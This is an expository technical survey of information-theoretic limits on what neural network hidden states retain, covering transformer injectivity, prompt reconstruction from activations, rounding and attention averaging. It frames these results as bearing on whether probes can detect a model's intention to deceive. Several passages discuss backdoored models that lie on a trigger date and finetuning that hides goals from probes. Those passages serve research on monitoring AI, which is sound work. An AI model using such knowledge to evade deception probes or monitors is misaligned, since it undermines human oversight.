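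Convolutional layers do discard much of their input in practice. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a small patch of a layer's input from the layer's output at that location in nine image classifiers. The decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer with filters larger than one pixel, but in seven of the nine networks it recovered only 10 to 40 percent at the last such layer.

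The amount recovered depended more consistently on how strongly a layer compressed its input than on the layer's depth. The decoder recovered almost everything, even deep in the network, when the output had more channels than the patches had significant directions of variation. The low figures are lower limits on what remained, because larger, nonlinear decoders recovered more and neighboring patches overlap. They are weak evidence about whether a yes-or-no signal survives, since such a signal can remain intact when most of the variance is gone.

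### Networks of unreliable binary neurons

SDPIs do give useful limits when every layer contains real noise. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, study networks whose neurons output 0 or 1 and make an error with probability ξ. They have in mind biological neurons and analog hardware, whose components are intrinsically noisy. They first prove an inequality for any step with finitely many inputs and outputs:

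η_KL ≤ 1 − min [Σ √(P(y|x) P(y|x′))]²

The sum runs over all outputs y, and the minimum is over pairs of different inputs x and x′. The sum measures how much the output distributions for x and x′ overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. For a deterministic layer whose output varies, the bound is therefore 1.

If all errors are independent, a layer of n neurons acts like n binary symmetric channels side by side. For a network with input X and output Y, the limit is then

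I(X; Y) ≤ H(X) · Π [1 − (4ξ(1 − ξ))ⁿ]

where the product has one factor for each layer and n is that layer's width. Each factor equals the bound for n parallel copies given earlier, because 4ξ(1 − ξ) is 1 − (1 − 2ξ)². The table shows how much the limit depends on width in an 80-layer network with an error rate of 20 percent.

| Neurons per layer | Largest fraction of the input's information that can reach the output |
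|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.99 |

The table gives upper limits, and the actual fraction can be far lower. Zhou and colleagues also find that the limit is lower when all the neurons in a layer occasionally fail together, even if each neuron's overall error rate is the same, because extra neurons provide less protection against shared errors.

Because each additional layer introduces more noise, the minimum number of neurons for a reliable result increases with depth. In noiseless networks, the minimum often decreases with depth, and a shallow network may need exponentially more neurons than a deep one to compute the same function. Zhou and colleagues combine the two constraints for the parity of 500 million bits, with an error rate of 37 percent per neuron and a required accuracy of 60 percent. Their limits are lowest at four layers, where the network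 needs at least about 61 neurons. Without noise, the corresponding limit is about 7 neurons for networks of up to six layers. A network that meets these minimums might still not work.

The theorem does not cover transformers, because it assumes binary neurons and excludes connections that skip a layer, which every transformer has. Even for a network it does cover, the limit would be almost meaningless at a width of several thousand neurons unless the error rate was close to 50 percent.

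### Why measurements of compression disagree

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported measurements that seemed to show a deterministic network losing information. They trained a small network with tanh units and estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the correct label. A plot of one quantity against the other is called the information plane. The estimated information about the input fell slowly during most of training. They called this decrease "compression" and proposed that it helps a network perform well on new data.

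In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed that the true mutual information could not have changed. The tanh function is strictly increasing, and a network of such units sends different inputs to different outputs for all but a negligible set of weights. The experiment used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so every layer held exactly 12 bits about the input throughout training. If the inputs had been continuous, the mutual information would have been infinite.

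The estimates fell because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's output into 30 bins before calculating the information. Binning treats nearby values as identical. During training, inputs of the same class moved closer together inside the network until many shared a bin, so the estimates tracked how tightly the network clustered its inputs. When Goldfeld and colleagues used smaller bins on the same network, the estimate approached 12 bits.

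Mutual information reflects clustering only if the network has actual noise. Goldfeld and colleagues added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every hidden unit and retrained the network. The information about the input then fell as the clusters tightened. When they also constrained the weights, most units stayed away from the extremes of tanh and the information barely fell, yet test accuracy rose from 97 to 98 percent. The network therefore did not need to compress information about the input to perform well on new data.

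Goldfeld and colleagues also examined a deterministic convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. It included two pooling steps, which Zhang and colleagues would count as contraction layers. Although Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each unit's output was positive, nearly all of 10,000 images produced distinct patterns at every layer. Pooling can merge inputs, but here it preserved almost all of the information about which image the network had received.

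*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews 20 such studies and concludes that results from different estimators are not directly comparable. Estimates can also appear to violate the DPI. In a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units, the estimated information about the input was higher at the fourth layer than at the third throughout training. The fourth layer has more units and therefore more possible combinations of bins. The DPI applies to the layers themselves, but it need not hold for their binned versions, because a binned layer is not generally a function of the binned layer before it.

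Geiger also describes a network of random binary neurons for which researchers could calculate the information exactly. The information about the input rose during training, with no compression phase.

The mutual information between a hidden state and a yes-or-no signal such as deception is finite, but it is hard to estimate when the hidden state has thousands of dimensions. Goldfeld and colleagues' method for noisy networks needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with a layer's width. For their small network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that the estimate was stable.

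*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* avoids the choice of bins by counting how often each class falls into each of a network's linear regions. This method fails when nearly every sample has a region to itself, which is typical even at modest depth. The estimate then approaches its maximum whether or not the network has learned to tell the classes apart. Merging regions with similar linear maps, as the paper's method allows, can reduce the problem, but someone must then choose how similar the maps have to be.

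### What departs from exact arithmetic in a running model

Dropout and other forms of training noise are normally switched off when a language model is in use. The remaining differences from exact arithmetic come from how computers store and add numbers.

Developers often quantize a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. This slightly changes the function the model computes, but the function is still fixed, so the layers still have a coefficient of 1. Some systems also quantize the hidden states or other intermediate values, which rounds them coarsely and can merge values that were different.

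Some rounding occurs even without quantization. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its scale and seven for its remaining digits. The gap between neighboring numbers it can represent therefore grows with their size. The gap is 1/128 for numbers between 1 and 2, and 2 for numbers between 256 and 512.

Suppose an early layer records a model's intention in one number of the residual stream, as 0.25 for deception and −0.25 for honesty. A later layer adds 200 to this number. The exact sums are 200.25 and 199.75, but bfloat16 stores both as 200, so the one bit of information is lost. If the later layer had added 3 instead, the sums would be 3.25 and 2.75, which bfloat16 can store exactly, and the bit would be preserved.

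Small additions to a large number can disappear in the same way. If the stored value is 200 and each of 80 layers adds 0.4, the exact total is 232. If the model rounds after every addition, the value remains 200.

Averaging over many runs would help recover a signal obscured by independent random noise, but not one erased by rounding, because the two sums above become 200 on every run. Rounding cannot merge two values that are more than one gap apart, however, and rounding a stored value again changes nothing. Because rounding is a deterministic step with many possible outputs, its coefficient is 1 even when it erases a particular signal. To erase the signal from a whole layer, rounding would have to merge the deceptive and honest versions of every number that carries the signal, at all token positions. The next section describes direct searches for such collisions, including in quantized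 models.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 falls halfway between two storable numbers and rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Graphics processors usually add long sums in a more precise format, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The order can depend on how the processor divides the work, which may change with the number of requests it handles together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different hidden states on different runs.

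This variation is real noise to an observer who does not know the order of addition, but it does not bring a layer's coefficient below 1. The variation that a single layer introduces is bounded, so two hidden states that are far enough apart can never lead to the same output. Vandenbroucque and colleagues showed that one such pair is enough to make the coefficient exactly 1. Within a layer, run-to-run variation can blur a signal only if the difference that carries it is about as small as the rounding errors.

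## Proof and tests that hidden states identify the prompt

Rounding can merge hidden states that differ only slightly, and parts of a transformer could merge different states even in exact arithmetic. Attention, for example, takes weighted averages, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. But a language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which limits the vectors that can reach a layer. The layer could therefore merge many pairs of vectors without merging two that come from different prompts.

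Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer almost never maps two different prompts to the same hidden state. They also searched trained models for exceptions and reconstructed prompts from hidden states. Their paper, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right, as most current language models do. Let θ stand for all of a model's parameters, and let r(s; θ) be the final layer's hidden state at the last token of a prompt s. Then, with probability one,

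r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s′

The probability refers to the random values that the parameters have before training. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Hidden states have at least four dimensions, and every layer has at least one attention head.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.
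- The initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- All arithmetic is exact.

The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, which has a corner at 0. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models and model families, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and found that all use real-analytic activation functions. The theorem does not cover models with ReLU units or quantized weights, so a blog post about the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, goes too far in concluding that such models will not be injective. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) expects that a related branch of mathematics would give a similar result for ReLU, but does not work it out.

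### Why a collision has probability zero

A real-analytic function equals a convergent power series around every point. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so does anything built from them by adding, multiplying, composing, or dividing by something that is never zero. A transformer consists entirely of such operations. For any two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their final states,

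h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

is therefore a real-analytic function of the parameters. The prompts collide wherever h(θ) = 0.

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero (a set with no volume). For example, with two parameters a and b, the function a² − b is zero along a parabola. A parabola has no area, so a point drawn at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on it. ReLU(a), which is not real-analytic, is zero on half of the plane.

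To show that h is not zero everywhere, we need only one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can make every layer add nothing and give different vectors to the two final positions or tokens. If they differ only earlier, a single attention head in the first layer can copy information about the first mismatched token to the last position. So h is not zero everywhere in either case, and the two prompts collide with probability zero.

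With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts has about 41,000 digits. The number of pairs is therefore enormous but finite, and finitely many sets of measure zero together still have measure zero.

This settles the matter for a model with random parameters. Training then moves the parameters in a direction that depends on the data, and it might move them into the collision set. One step of gradient descent with step size α is

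θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ)

where L is the training loss. To reach a set of measure zero with positive probability, the step would have to flatten a region that has volume onto a set that has none. This is possible only if the determinant of the step's derivative, I − α∇²L(θ), is zero throughout some set with positive volume. The determinant is itself real-analytic, so a single nonzero value rules this out. When all parameters are 0, it equals

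(1 − α²‖w‖²)ᵈ

where d is the width of the hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the next token and the target distribution. The length of w is always less than 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to every later step and to any choice of training batches.

Developers usually train models with more elaborate optimizers than the proof assumes, such as Adam, and they often clip gradients to limit their size and compute in low precision. Von Strauss extends the argument to smooth optimizers, including an idealized Adam, but not to clipped gradients or low-precision updates. A computer also stores each parameter as one of finitely many values, and any finite set has measure zero, so the theorem cannot guarantee anything about a stored model. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between hidden states,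 so two states that are 10⁻³⁰ apart count as different. Only measurements can show whether the hidden states of actual models stay far enough apart to matter.

### What this means for a signal in the prompt

If the last hidden state determines the prompt, it carries all the information that the prompt carries about any signal. The result also holds at every earlier layer. The attention head in the proof sits in the first layer, so the same construction separates two prompts at whatever layer a probe reads, and von Strauss proves a layer-by-layer version of the theorem. In exact arithmetic, the chain of inequalities for an 80-layer model therefore becomes a chain of equalities:

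I(S; X₀) = I(S; X₁) = … = I(S; X₈₀)

Pimentel and colleagues had to assume something similar for BERT. The theorem is also stronger than their assumption, because the hidden state at the last position alone determines the whole prompt. The same result holds for any beginning portion of a prompt, so the hidden state at any position determines every token up to and including that position.

In Okamoto and Sarti's experiment, a probe on a single position detected the conversation partner's expertise most accurately at layer 8 and could barely detect it by layer 40. In exact arithmetic, the layer-40 state at that position still determined the entire dialogue, so it held as much information about the partner's expertise as the layer-8 state did.

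At finite precision, the vector at a single position cannot be unique for every long prompt. A vector of 4,096 numbers in bfloat16 contains 65,536 bits, and specifying one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more sequences of 4,000 tokens than possible vectors, so some sequences must produce the same vector. Almost all sequences of that length are random strings that nobody would write, so this does not show that realistic prompts collide. The argument also does not limit a whole layer, because each additional token adds another vector.

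### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They computed the last-token state of each prompt and compared all pairs, about 5 billion. No two prompts had the same state at any layer of any model they tested. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts' states in four of the models.

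| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but even the smallest distance in the table is a thousand times larger. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

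A random sample might miss rare collisions, so they also searched around the most similar prompts. They took the 10 prompts whose states were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3-1B, which has about 262,000 tokens, this meant comparing 343 billion pairs. Again they found no collision. But extensions of the same prompt differ in their final token, whose own vector enters the residual stream at the position being read. An early sign of deception is a harder case because the difference is far back in the text.

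Another of their tests comes closer to that case. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same instruction to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". Every prompt therefore had the same last token and the same correct continuation, "dog". Any difference between the last-token states had to come from the earlier text through attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two of these states was 0.046 at the first layer and 6.2 at the last, so the final state still distinguished the passages even though the correct next word was always the same.

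### Recovering the prompt

If hidden states determine the prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states of all positions at one layer. It starts at position 1, where the state depends only on the first token, and runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state. It then keeps that token and tests candidates for position 2, and so on to the end of the prompt.

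SIPIT recovers the prompt one position at a time, which makes the search feasible. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, but SIPIT needs at most a million tests to find the right one. It usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took more than an hour per prompt. HardPrompts, an existing method that the researchers adapted for comparison, recovered none of the prompts.

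These results confirm that a whole layer preserves the text, as the chain of equalities requires, but they do not show that anyone can read the text from the last position alone. The theorem implies that this is possible in principle. However, without the intermediate states, a search cannot confirm one token at a time, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to translate a single last-token state into input vectors for another language model, which then writes out a reconstruction of the original text. On 16-token Wikipedia passages, it recovered roughly half of the tokens. It recovered meaning better, scoring 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1 for matching the original topic across the four models whose states it decoded.

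Recovery became worse as the passages grew longer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to an information bottleneck in the last-token state, but the theorem suggests that the decoder is responsible. Specifying 16 tokens takes fewer than 300 bits, a tiny part of what the state can hold. The reconstructions also kept improving as the number of training examples rose from 10,000 to 640,000, although the information in the hidden states did not change.

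*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) shows the same dependence on effort when the states of all positions are available. Słowikowski and Majewski adjust a continuous vector at each position until it reproduces the observed state of GPT-2 Small, then look for a matching token. With 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised this to about 84 percent, and increasing the candidates to 10,000 as well raised it to 97.5 percent.

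Słowikowski and Majewski compared methods on 100 prompts. The most thorough version of their method recovered 96 percent, while SIPIT recovered all of them and was about 47 times faster. The failures therefore came from the search method, since the states contained enough information for SIPIT. Most errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose vectors lie close to those of other tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski could also detect failures without knowing the original text, because running a wrong token through the model does not reproduce the observed state.

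### Quantized weights and quantized states

Quantizing the hidden states is much more likely to cause collisions than quantizing the weights, because it rounds the vectors that must stay distinct.

Nikolaou and colleagues quantized only the weights. They found no collisions in three models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights, or in a 4-bit version of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They write that quantization more than doubled the minimum distances, but at 4 bits their figures show this for only one of the three models. The distances grew by factors of 2.4 to 5.2 at 8 bits and 1.5 to 2.1 at 4 bits, though this might only be because the vectors became longer. SIPIT still recovered all 50 of the 10-token prompts they tried on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

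Von Strauss quantized the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. Before quantization, no two prompts collided, meaning that they had identical last-token states, at any layer, even with the ordinary rounding from running the models in bfloat16. Rounding the saved states to 8 bits caused no collisions either. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

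How much rounding a set of states can tolerate depends on its margin, m, the smallest distance between any two of them. If every state moves by less than m/2, no two can meet. If states can move further than that, some change will merge the closest pair. When rounding uses a grid with spacing δ for each of d numbers, a state moves by at most √d · δ/2, so collisions are impossible as long as

δ < m / √d

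For a model with 4,096 numbers per state, a spacing of less than 1/64 of the margin is sufficient. A larger spacing can also work, since rounding errors rarely all push two states toward each other.

The 4-bit test provides limited evidence about a running model for two reasons. First, Von Strauss used a single grid for each layer, wide enough to include the largest number in any state. A few unusually large values can make such a grid coarse for all the others, so a more careful method might avoid some collisions. Second, Von Strauss rounded only saved copies, so later layers still received the original states. The test is therefore most relevant to a probe that reads compressed records of a model's activations. If a model passed 4-bit states from layer to layer, later layers could not restore a distinction that rounding had removed from every position.

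Random noise can also make a prompt unrecoverable. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested whether adding Gaussian noise to hidden states could protect users' privacy. An inversion method recovered 94 percent of GPT-2 prompts exactly from states without noise, but none after Bell added noise that was strongest in the numbers that least affect the model's predictions.

However, noise that hid the prompt also made those predictions less accurate. Bell tested 1,536 versions of the noise against an attacker who knew its distribution and had to pick the right prompt from a list. None gave even moderate privacy while keeping the predictions moderately accurate. This suggests that the information identifying a prompt is not confined to tiny differences that any disturbance would erase.

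### Distances by depth and prompt length

In the table of minimum distances, prompts are hundreds of times farther apart at the last layer than at the first. Hidden states also grow longer with depth, so the larger distances don't by themselves show that late layers are the safest place for a probe. Von Strauss took a low percentile of the distances from each prompt to its nearest neighbor and divided it by the average length of the vectors in that layer. On this scale, separation stayed roughly constant across layers.

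Whether the scaling matters depends on the type of disturbance. Noise of a fixed size does less damage in later layers, where distances are larger. But the gaps between bfloat16 numbers grow in proportion to the numbers, so longer vectors offer no extra protection against this rounding. The scaled distances give no evidence that prompts become either harder or easier to tell apart in later layers.

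Von Strauss also varied prompt length from 16 to 512 tokens. The scaled distance to the nearest neighbor remained fairly stable. Von Strauss also divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ. This ratio fell as prompts grew longer, especially in the larger models, which Von Strauss takes as a sign that separation per changed token weakens in long contexts.

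Much of that decline may come from the measure itself. It used randomly chosen pairs of prompts, which differ at nearly every position, so going from 16 to 512 tokens makes the divisor about 32 times larger even if the states are just as far apart. A direct test would change one early token in prompts of different lengths and measure how far the final state moves.

### What a failed probe can show

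Nikolaou and colleagues infer from their results that missing information is not why a probe or an inversion method fails. The evidence mostly supports this inference for signals in the prompt, but only if the probe reads a position after the signal has appeared and the states are precise enough to keep the relevant prompts distinct. The inference would fail for a probe that reads heavily compressed states, such as the 4-bit copies.

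The theorem also applies to an untrained transformer with random weights. Its hidden states preserve an instruction to deceive as completely as a trained model's do, and as completely as the prompt itself does. The presence of this information therefore does not show that a model represents deception in a way that affects its behavior.

Injectivity has no bearing on choices a model makes by sampling later tokens, because those tokens are not yet in the prompt. It also does not guarantee that hidden states reveal a goal that training put into the weights. Suppose finetuning changes only layers 60 to 80 of a model. The original and finetuned versions may both be injective, but their hidden states up to layer 59 are identical for every prompt. A probe on those layers cannot distinguish the two versions, even though it could in principle recover the whole prompt.

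A goal in the weights may also depend on a trigger. If training has made a model lie whenever the prompt mentions a certain date, the hidden state determines the date and therefore whether the model will lie. But someone who reconstructed the whole prompt would see only an ordinary date. To recognize it as a trigger, they would need to know the rule, run the model, or train a probe on examples of its lies.

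Even when the signal is in the prompt, extracting it can be difficult. The collision tests measure distances between the hidden states of individual prompts, whereas a linear probe has to separate all deceptive prompts from all honest ones with a single boundary. Suppose the hidden states of 100 prompts are the numbers 1 to 100, with odd numbers for deceptive prompts and even numbers for honest ones. Every state is distinct and determines its label, but the best single threshold classifies only 51 of the 100 prompts correctly. A more flexible probe could memorize all 100 labels, but it would work on new prompts only if it had learned the odd-even rule.

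## Attention, residual connections and the survival of early signals

Injectivity keeps the hidden states of different prompts distinct, but it doesn't limit how small the difference between them can become. Rounding or unrelated content in the same vector may eventually hide a difference that shrinks at every layer. Attention tends to shrink differences because it averages over tokens. The residual connection tends to preserve them by carrying each vector forward and adding the layer's output to it.

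### Attention as averaging over tokens

An attention head computes a score for every pair of positions. It converts the scores for position i into weights Aᵢⱼ, which are never negative and sum to 1. The head's output at position i is a weighted average:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a linear function of the vector at position j. The weights form the attention matrix A, with one row for each position.

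Suppose two tokens hold the values 1 and 0, and their rows of weights are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After averaging, they hold 0.7 and 0.4, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 0.3. The Dobrushin coefficient κ(A), the total variation distance between the two most different rows, is also 0.3. In general, the gap between the largest and smallest values after averaging is at most κ(A) times the gap before. Ten layers with these weights would reduce a gap of 1 to about 0.000006.

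This coefficient does not limit how much information survives, because attention computes the average exactly. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the values 1 and 0 from 0.7 and 0.4 by solving two linear equations. Averaging makes the difference between the values smaller, but information is lost only if something else then obscures that difference. The coefficient would be a limit if the weights were probabilities, for example if a walker jumped at random from token to token and an observer tried to work out where the walk began.

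### Rank collapse

*Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that attention alone drives all tokens toward the same vector. Researchers call this rank collapse because the matrix of hidden states has rank one when every position holds the same vector. Skip connections and feed-forward networks counteract it.

Without them, the collapse is doubly exponential, because tokens that are more alike also have more similar attention weights. Apart from scaling, the score for positions i and j is xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where W is a matrix of learned weights. Suppose that each vector xᵢ is a common vector r plus a deviation dᵢ of size ε. The score is then

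rᵀWr + dᵢᵀWr + rᵀWdⱼ + dᵢᵀWdⱼ

The terms rᵀWr and dᵢᵀWr do not depend on j, so they cancel when the head converts scores to weights. The term rᵀWdⱼ is the same in every row, so only dᵢᵀWdⱼ makes the rows differ. Its size is proportional to ε², and so is the coefficient κ(A). Averaging therefore reduces deviations of size ε to about ε³. If the constants are 1, deviations of 0.1 shrink to 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻²⁷ over three layers.

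Rank collapse removes differences between positions within a prompt, whereas a probe for deception compares different prompts. Suppose an instruction to deceive adds 1 to one number in the activation vector at one of 100 positions. If attention averages uniformly over all positions, every position receives 0.01. All positions are now identical, but each still differs by 0.01 from the same position in an honest prompt. A signal that depends only on which position holds the 1 would disappear, because the average is the same wherever the 1 is.

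### Attention rollout with a residual connection

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, includes the skip connection in a simple way. It averages the attention matrices of all heads in a layer into one matrix A, and then averages A with the identity matrix I, which leaves every token as it is:

Ã = ½(I + A)

The rollout R is the product of these matrices over all L layers:

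R = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁

Row i of R would give each input token's share of the final vector at position i if copying and averaging were the only operations.

To bound the coefficient of one layer, take any two rows of Ã. The corresponding rows of I each have a single 1 in a different place, so the distance between them is 1. The corresponding rows of A are at most κ(A) apart. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two averages is no more than the average of the distances, which gives

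κ(Ã) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A))

Multiplying these bounds gives an upper limit for the whole rollout. If κ(A) is 0.6 at each of 24 layers, the limit is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.005. Without the skip connections, it would be 0.6²⁴, or about 0.000005.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, use this bound to study transformers that process tables, where each token stands for one variable. They prove that a rollout with a small coefficient has nearly identical rows, which means that every token draws on the inputs in nearly the same proportions. In models trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rollout contracted more strongly with depth. Biccari and colleagues caution that nearly identical rows are not in themselves evidence that a model has learned anything.

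Each layer's coefficient, κ(Ã), also has a proven lower limit of (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)) for N tokens, which is 0.498 for 256 tokens. Multiplying the layers' coefficients therefore cannot show that differences shrink by much more than half per layer, even if attention averages all tokens uniformly.

With only two tokens, this lower limit is 0, and a skip connection can erase the difference between them. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives the example of two tokens that attend only to each other. The rows of A are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so κ(A) is 1, and attention alone swaps the two vectors without bringing them closer. But both rows of Ã = ½(I + A) are (½, ½), so κ(Ã) is 0. If the tokens hold 1 and −1, attention outputs −1 and 1, and adding the original values gives 0 at both positions.

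Rola proves that the bound is exact if and only if, for some pair of rows that differ the most, each row's token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other token attends to it. Random matrices meet this condition 24 to 30 percent of the time. Among image-patch tokens in three sizes of DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta, it held for all but 10 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer. In transformers for tables, it held in only 11 to 44 percent of cases.

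### A near-zero coefficient without collapse

Even when nearly every layer's bound is exact, their product can be far too high. Rola compared the two on 512 images.

| Model | Layers | Average upper bound | Measured coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.44 | 0.093 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.36 | 0.075 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.065 | 0.0022 |

There are two reasons for the gap. Successive layers, multiplied together, usually contract differences far more than you would expect from their separate coefficients. Rola also averaged the rollouts of all 512 images before measuring the coefficient, which can only lower it, so the coefficient for a single image may be higher than 0.0022.

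DINOv2-L's patch features work well for labeling individual pixels and estimating their distance from the camera, which would be impossible if the patches had become interchangeable. Yet a coefficient of 0.0022, taken literally, means that all patches of an image end up with almost the same mixture of the input patches. Rola concludes that the parts of the network that rollout omits must keep the patches distinct.

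Rollout omits the feed-forward networks, the normalization steps, and the matrices that determine what each head reads and writes. These matrices can protect a signal from averaging. For example, if heads read a signal from one number in the residual stream but write their output to other numbers, the original stays intact at every layer. Rollout would still treat it as averaged away. Rollout also gives the skip connection a fixed weight of ½, whereas DINOv2 learns how strongly to add each layer's output.

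Rola did not test decoder-only language models, where the first token can attend only to itself, so its row of A is always (1, 0, …, 0). The distance between this row and another token's row is 1 minus the weight that the other token gives to the first token. If any token gives the first token only 5 percent of its weight, κ(A) is at least 0.95, however thoroughly the other tokens mix. The coefficient then mostly reflects attention to the first few positions, so the DINOv2 figures do not carry over directly to language models.

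### When a residual layer can be inverted

A skip connection adds a layer's input x to its output f(x), but this alone does not ensure that x can be recovered from the sum. Behrmann and colleagues (2018) show in *Invertible Residual Networks* that it is enough for the Lipschitz constant of f to be below 1. This constant is the largest factor by which f can multiply the distance between two inputs.

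For any two inputs x and y, the outputs f(x) and f(y) are at most L‖x − y‖ apart. They can therefore cancel only part of the difference between x and y:

‖(x + f(x)) − (y + f(y))‖ ≥ (1 − L) ‖x − y‖

Different inputs therefore give different sums. We can recover x from a sum s by starting with any guess g and repeatedly replacing g with s − f(g). *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) describes this procedure and notes that it converges exponentially fast. For example, if f(x) = −0.5x and s = 1, starting from 1 gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2.

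Invertibility does not guarantee that a difference stays large. With L = 0.01, a difference keeps at least 0.99⁸⁰, or 45 percent, of its size over 80 layers. With L = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum falls to 8 × 10⁻²⁵ of its original size.

Behrmann and colleagues rescale each layer during training to keep L, the Lipschitz constant of f, below 1, which developers of language models do not normally do. When L is 1 or more, a layer that outputs x + f(x) may or may not be invertible. L is 1 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, but the first layer outputs 2x, from which x can be recovered, and the second always outputs 0.

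### Layers that write against the residual stream

A layer can cancel one feature without changing the rest of the vector. Suppose the residual stream vector x stores a sign of deception along a unit vector w, with value w · x. If a layer adds −(w · x)w, the sum has no component along w, and no probe can recover the signal from that direction at later layers. Copies may remain in other directions or at other positions.

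Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such cancellation in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. On ten grade-school math problems, they measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it was added to. They interpret a negative value, which means that the output points partly against the existing vector, as a sign that the layer is erasing features, and a positive value as a sign that it is strengthening them.

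The similarity was near zero at the first layer and mostly positive over the next few. It then tended to be negative through most of the rest of the first half, before switching sharply to positive around the middle of the model. Each layer's output also shrank relative to the residual stream at about this point and grew again only in the last few layers.

This pattern may help explain why Okamoto and Sarti's probe could no longer recover the conversation partner's expertise by layer 40, halfway through Llama-3.3-70B, a closely related model. But neither study tested whether layers wrote against the direction that encoded expertise.

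Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it cannot show what happens to a particular signal. If the residual stream is (10, 1) and a layer adds (−1, 0.5), the similarity between the two is negative, but the second component grows from 1 to 1.5. Csordás and colleagues also note that the measure does not detect new features when a layer erases and writes at the same time.

### Predicting later states from earlier ones

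*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) measured how well an earlier hidden state predicts a later one. In BERT, assuming that the state does not change gave poor predictions between most pairs of layers, while a fitted linear map did much better. The skip connection therefore does not keep the state nearly constant, but a linear map can predict much of the change.

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used a linear map plus a constant to predict the state at one layer from the state at an earlier layer, for selected layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. The earlier state explained a large share of the variation in the later one, though in Gemma this share fell as the distance between the layers increased from four to eight.

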